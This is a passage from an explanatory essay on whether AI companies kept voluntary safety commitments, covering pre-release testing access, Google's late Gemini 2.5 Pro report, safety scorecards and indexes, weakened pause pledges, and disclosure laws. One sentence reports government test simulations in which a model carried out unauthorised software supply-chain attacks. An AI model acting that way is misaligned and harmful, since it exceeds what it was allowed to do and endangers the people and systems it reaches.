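On the summit's second day, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. All six companies in the CFI ranking took part in the session. The official record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that testing should happen before and after deployment. No company promised to provide a specified level of access to a particular model by a set date.

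In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, concluded from the story in its newsletter that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without giving AISI time to test them first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. The Bletchley statement partly supports this argument, because it describes each government's role in testing models "developed within their countries".

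Readers of the newsletter then asked where the companies had made this commitment, and nobody could produce a text. One reader thought there had probably been a verbal agreement whose details were never settled. Stein-Perlman suspected the companies had never promised early access at all. But the companies Politico quoted did not deny making a promise, even though a denial would have been the obvious reply. They seem to have fallen short of what Sunak had announced, but not of any written commitment that has come to light.

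The accounts of who gave access are also incomplete. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, mentions one test of a frontier model before deployment and "real engagement from the leading companies", without naming any of them. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind deserved only limited credit, because AISI had received a system with its safety training and filters in place, not the unprotected version the UK government had recommended for outside testers.

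If Politico was right, the CFI ranking was a poor guide to which company would cooperate first, since Anthropic came top but had not yet given access. The scores for individual areas were more useful, because the companies' low marks for sharing information with governments were a reasonable warning.

Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that sharing models for testing was still voluntary in September 2025. Such testing can reveal things that no policy could. In September 2026, AISI published test results from simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

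### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most capable model yet, without a report on its safety tests. Such reports are usually model cards or longer "system cards". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) listed three sets of promises that this appeared to break: the White House commitments, a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries in October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. In Seoul, Google had promised to be open about its risk assessments, except where information was dangerous or commercially sensitive, and to explain whether and how outsiders were involved in them.

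Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It called the model a "preview" and said the detailed report would come with the final version, but anyone could already use the preview. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name the outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through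 rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It also said that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release.

OpenAI and Meta had similar problems to Google. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 too short.

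This is the strongest of the three cases for publishing commitments. Journalists could see without inside information that the report was missing, and the parliamentarians could hold Google to its written pledges. The pressure may have helped produce the later documents, although Google had said from the start that a report was coming. Even so, the public waited five months to learn when AISI had received the model.

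### Scoring actions as well as words

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so broader surveys are a useful check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreeing on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

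The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta tied at 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The same four companies lead the CFI ranking, in a different order, and Amazon and Meta are behind them there too.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, even though its 2023 policy made promises about unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues either didn't find those promises or didn't accept them as evidence. A company may also score zero because it keeps its defences secret, since describing them in detail may help thieves. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

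This study measures conduct more directly than the CFI report did, but it also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and news reports, and they gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions conflicted with them. OpenAI therefore got its point for advancing AI safety research, even though it had disbanded the team with the 20% pledge seven months before the study's cut-off date.

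Stein-Perlman took a different approach with AI Lab Watch, a website he launched on his own in April 2024. He listed actions that companies should take to reduce risk and scored the leading developers on whether they were taking them. Security was again hard to score. When a reader suggested that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, Stein-Perlman agreed, but he had found no objective criteria based on public information that would capture the difference. In 2023, Gray had likewise been more impressed by Amazon's security as a company than by Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but he didn't know whether Amazon's AI teams met the same standard.

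Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in 2025 and added a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", but he thought they were much better than nothing. He mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on the widest range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including policies, safety benchmarks, news investigations and answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The indicators had no fixed weights, and the final grades are averages.

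Two of the six areas allow a rough comparison between documents and results. "Safety frameworks" covers companies' published policies on severe risks, and "current harms" covers benchmark results, safeguards, reported incidents and military use.

| Company | Published a framework? | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C |
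| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

Among the top three companies, those with better frameworks had equal or better results, but this pattern does not hold lower in the ranking. Meta and xAI have frameworks but did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. Some mismatch is expected because the frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, while many of the recorded harms involve matters such as child safety and self-harm. A framework does not guarantee that a company's products are safe in other respects.

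Meta rose from sixth place in the index's previous edition to fourth. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more testing, and rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Its rank slightly overstates how well it did, because its overall score of 1.32 is well below Google DeepMind's 2.01 and the index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon. The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

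The survey produced some information missing from the companies' policies. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Some evaluators consider that too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a dangerous model could already cause harm during training or internal tests.

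The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely reveal it. The grades also depend on who assigns them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, an objection Meta could also have raised in 2023.

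### Was there a race to the top?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had hoped that public comparison would push companies to compete on safety. One company had a published framework in October 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025. It is hard to say how much the scoring contributed, because companies also promised governments in Seoul that they would write such frameworks, and later faced legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer it. He has an interest in believing this, and xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not answer this one.

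The content of the frameworks is less encouraging. According to the institute's 2026 reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
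- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated, though the reviewers gave fewer details.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made their pledges after the CFI scoring and then weakened them, all in less than three years.

A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making the world any safer. This is a reasonable argument for making a pause conditional on rivals pausing too, and Anthropic has defended its new policy on similar grounds. But if every company waits for the others, none has to stop. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

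Competition seems to have been more effective at getting companies to write safety frameworks than at getting them to keep the commitments that could hurt their business. A framework costs little to write and immediately improves a company's ranking, while a pause could lose it customers and its place among the leading developers. The rankings did at least make it visible when companies weakened their commitments, because reviewers could compare the new texts with the old ones.

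### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary practices legal duties for the largest developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to defend under this rule. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who reveal serious dangers. That protection matters because OpenAI's shortfall came to light only through insiders.

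SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, for example by removing a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require developers to let outsiders test their models. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. For the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office with a report on each model, and in many cases use independent evaluators. The regulator therefore gets information that the CFI scorers did not have, but the public may see only a summary.

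In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. If the evaluators could report what they found, this would be closer to what Soares asked for in 2023 than any published policy.
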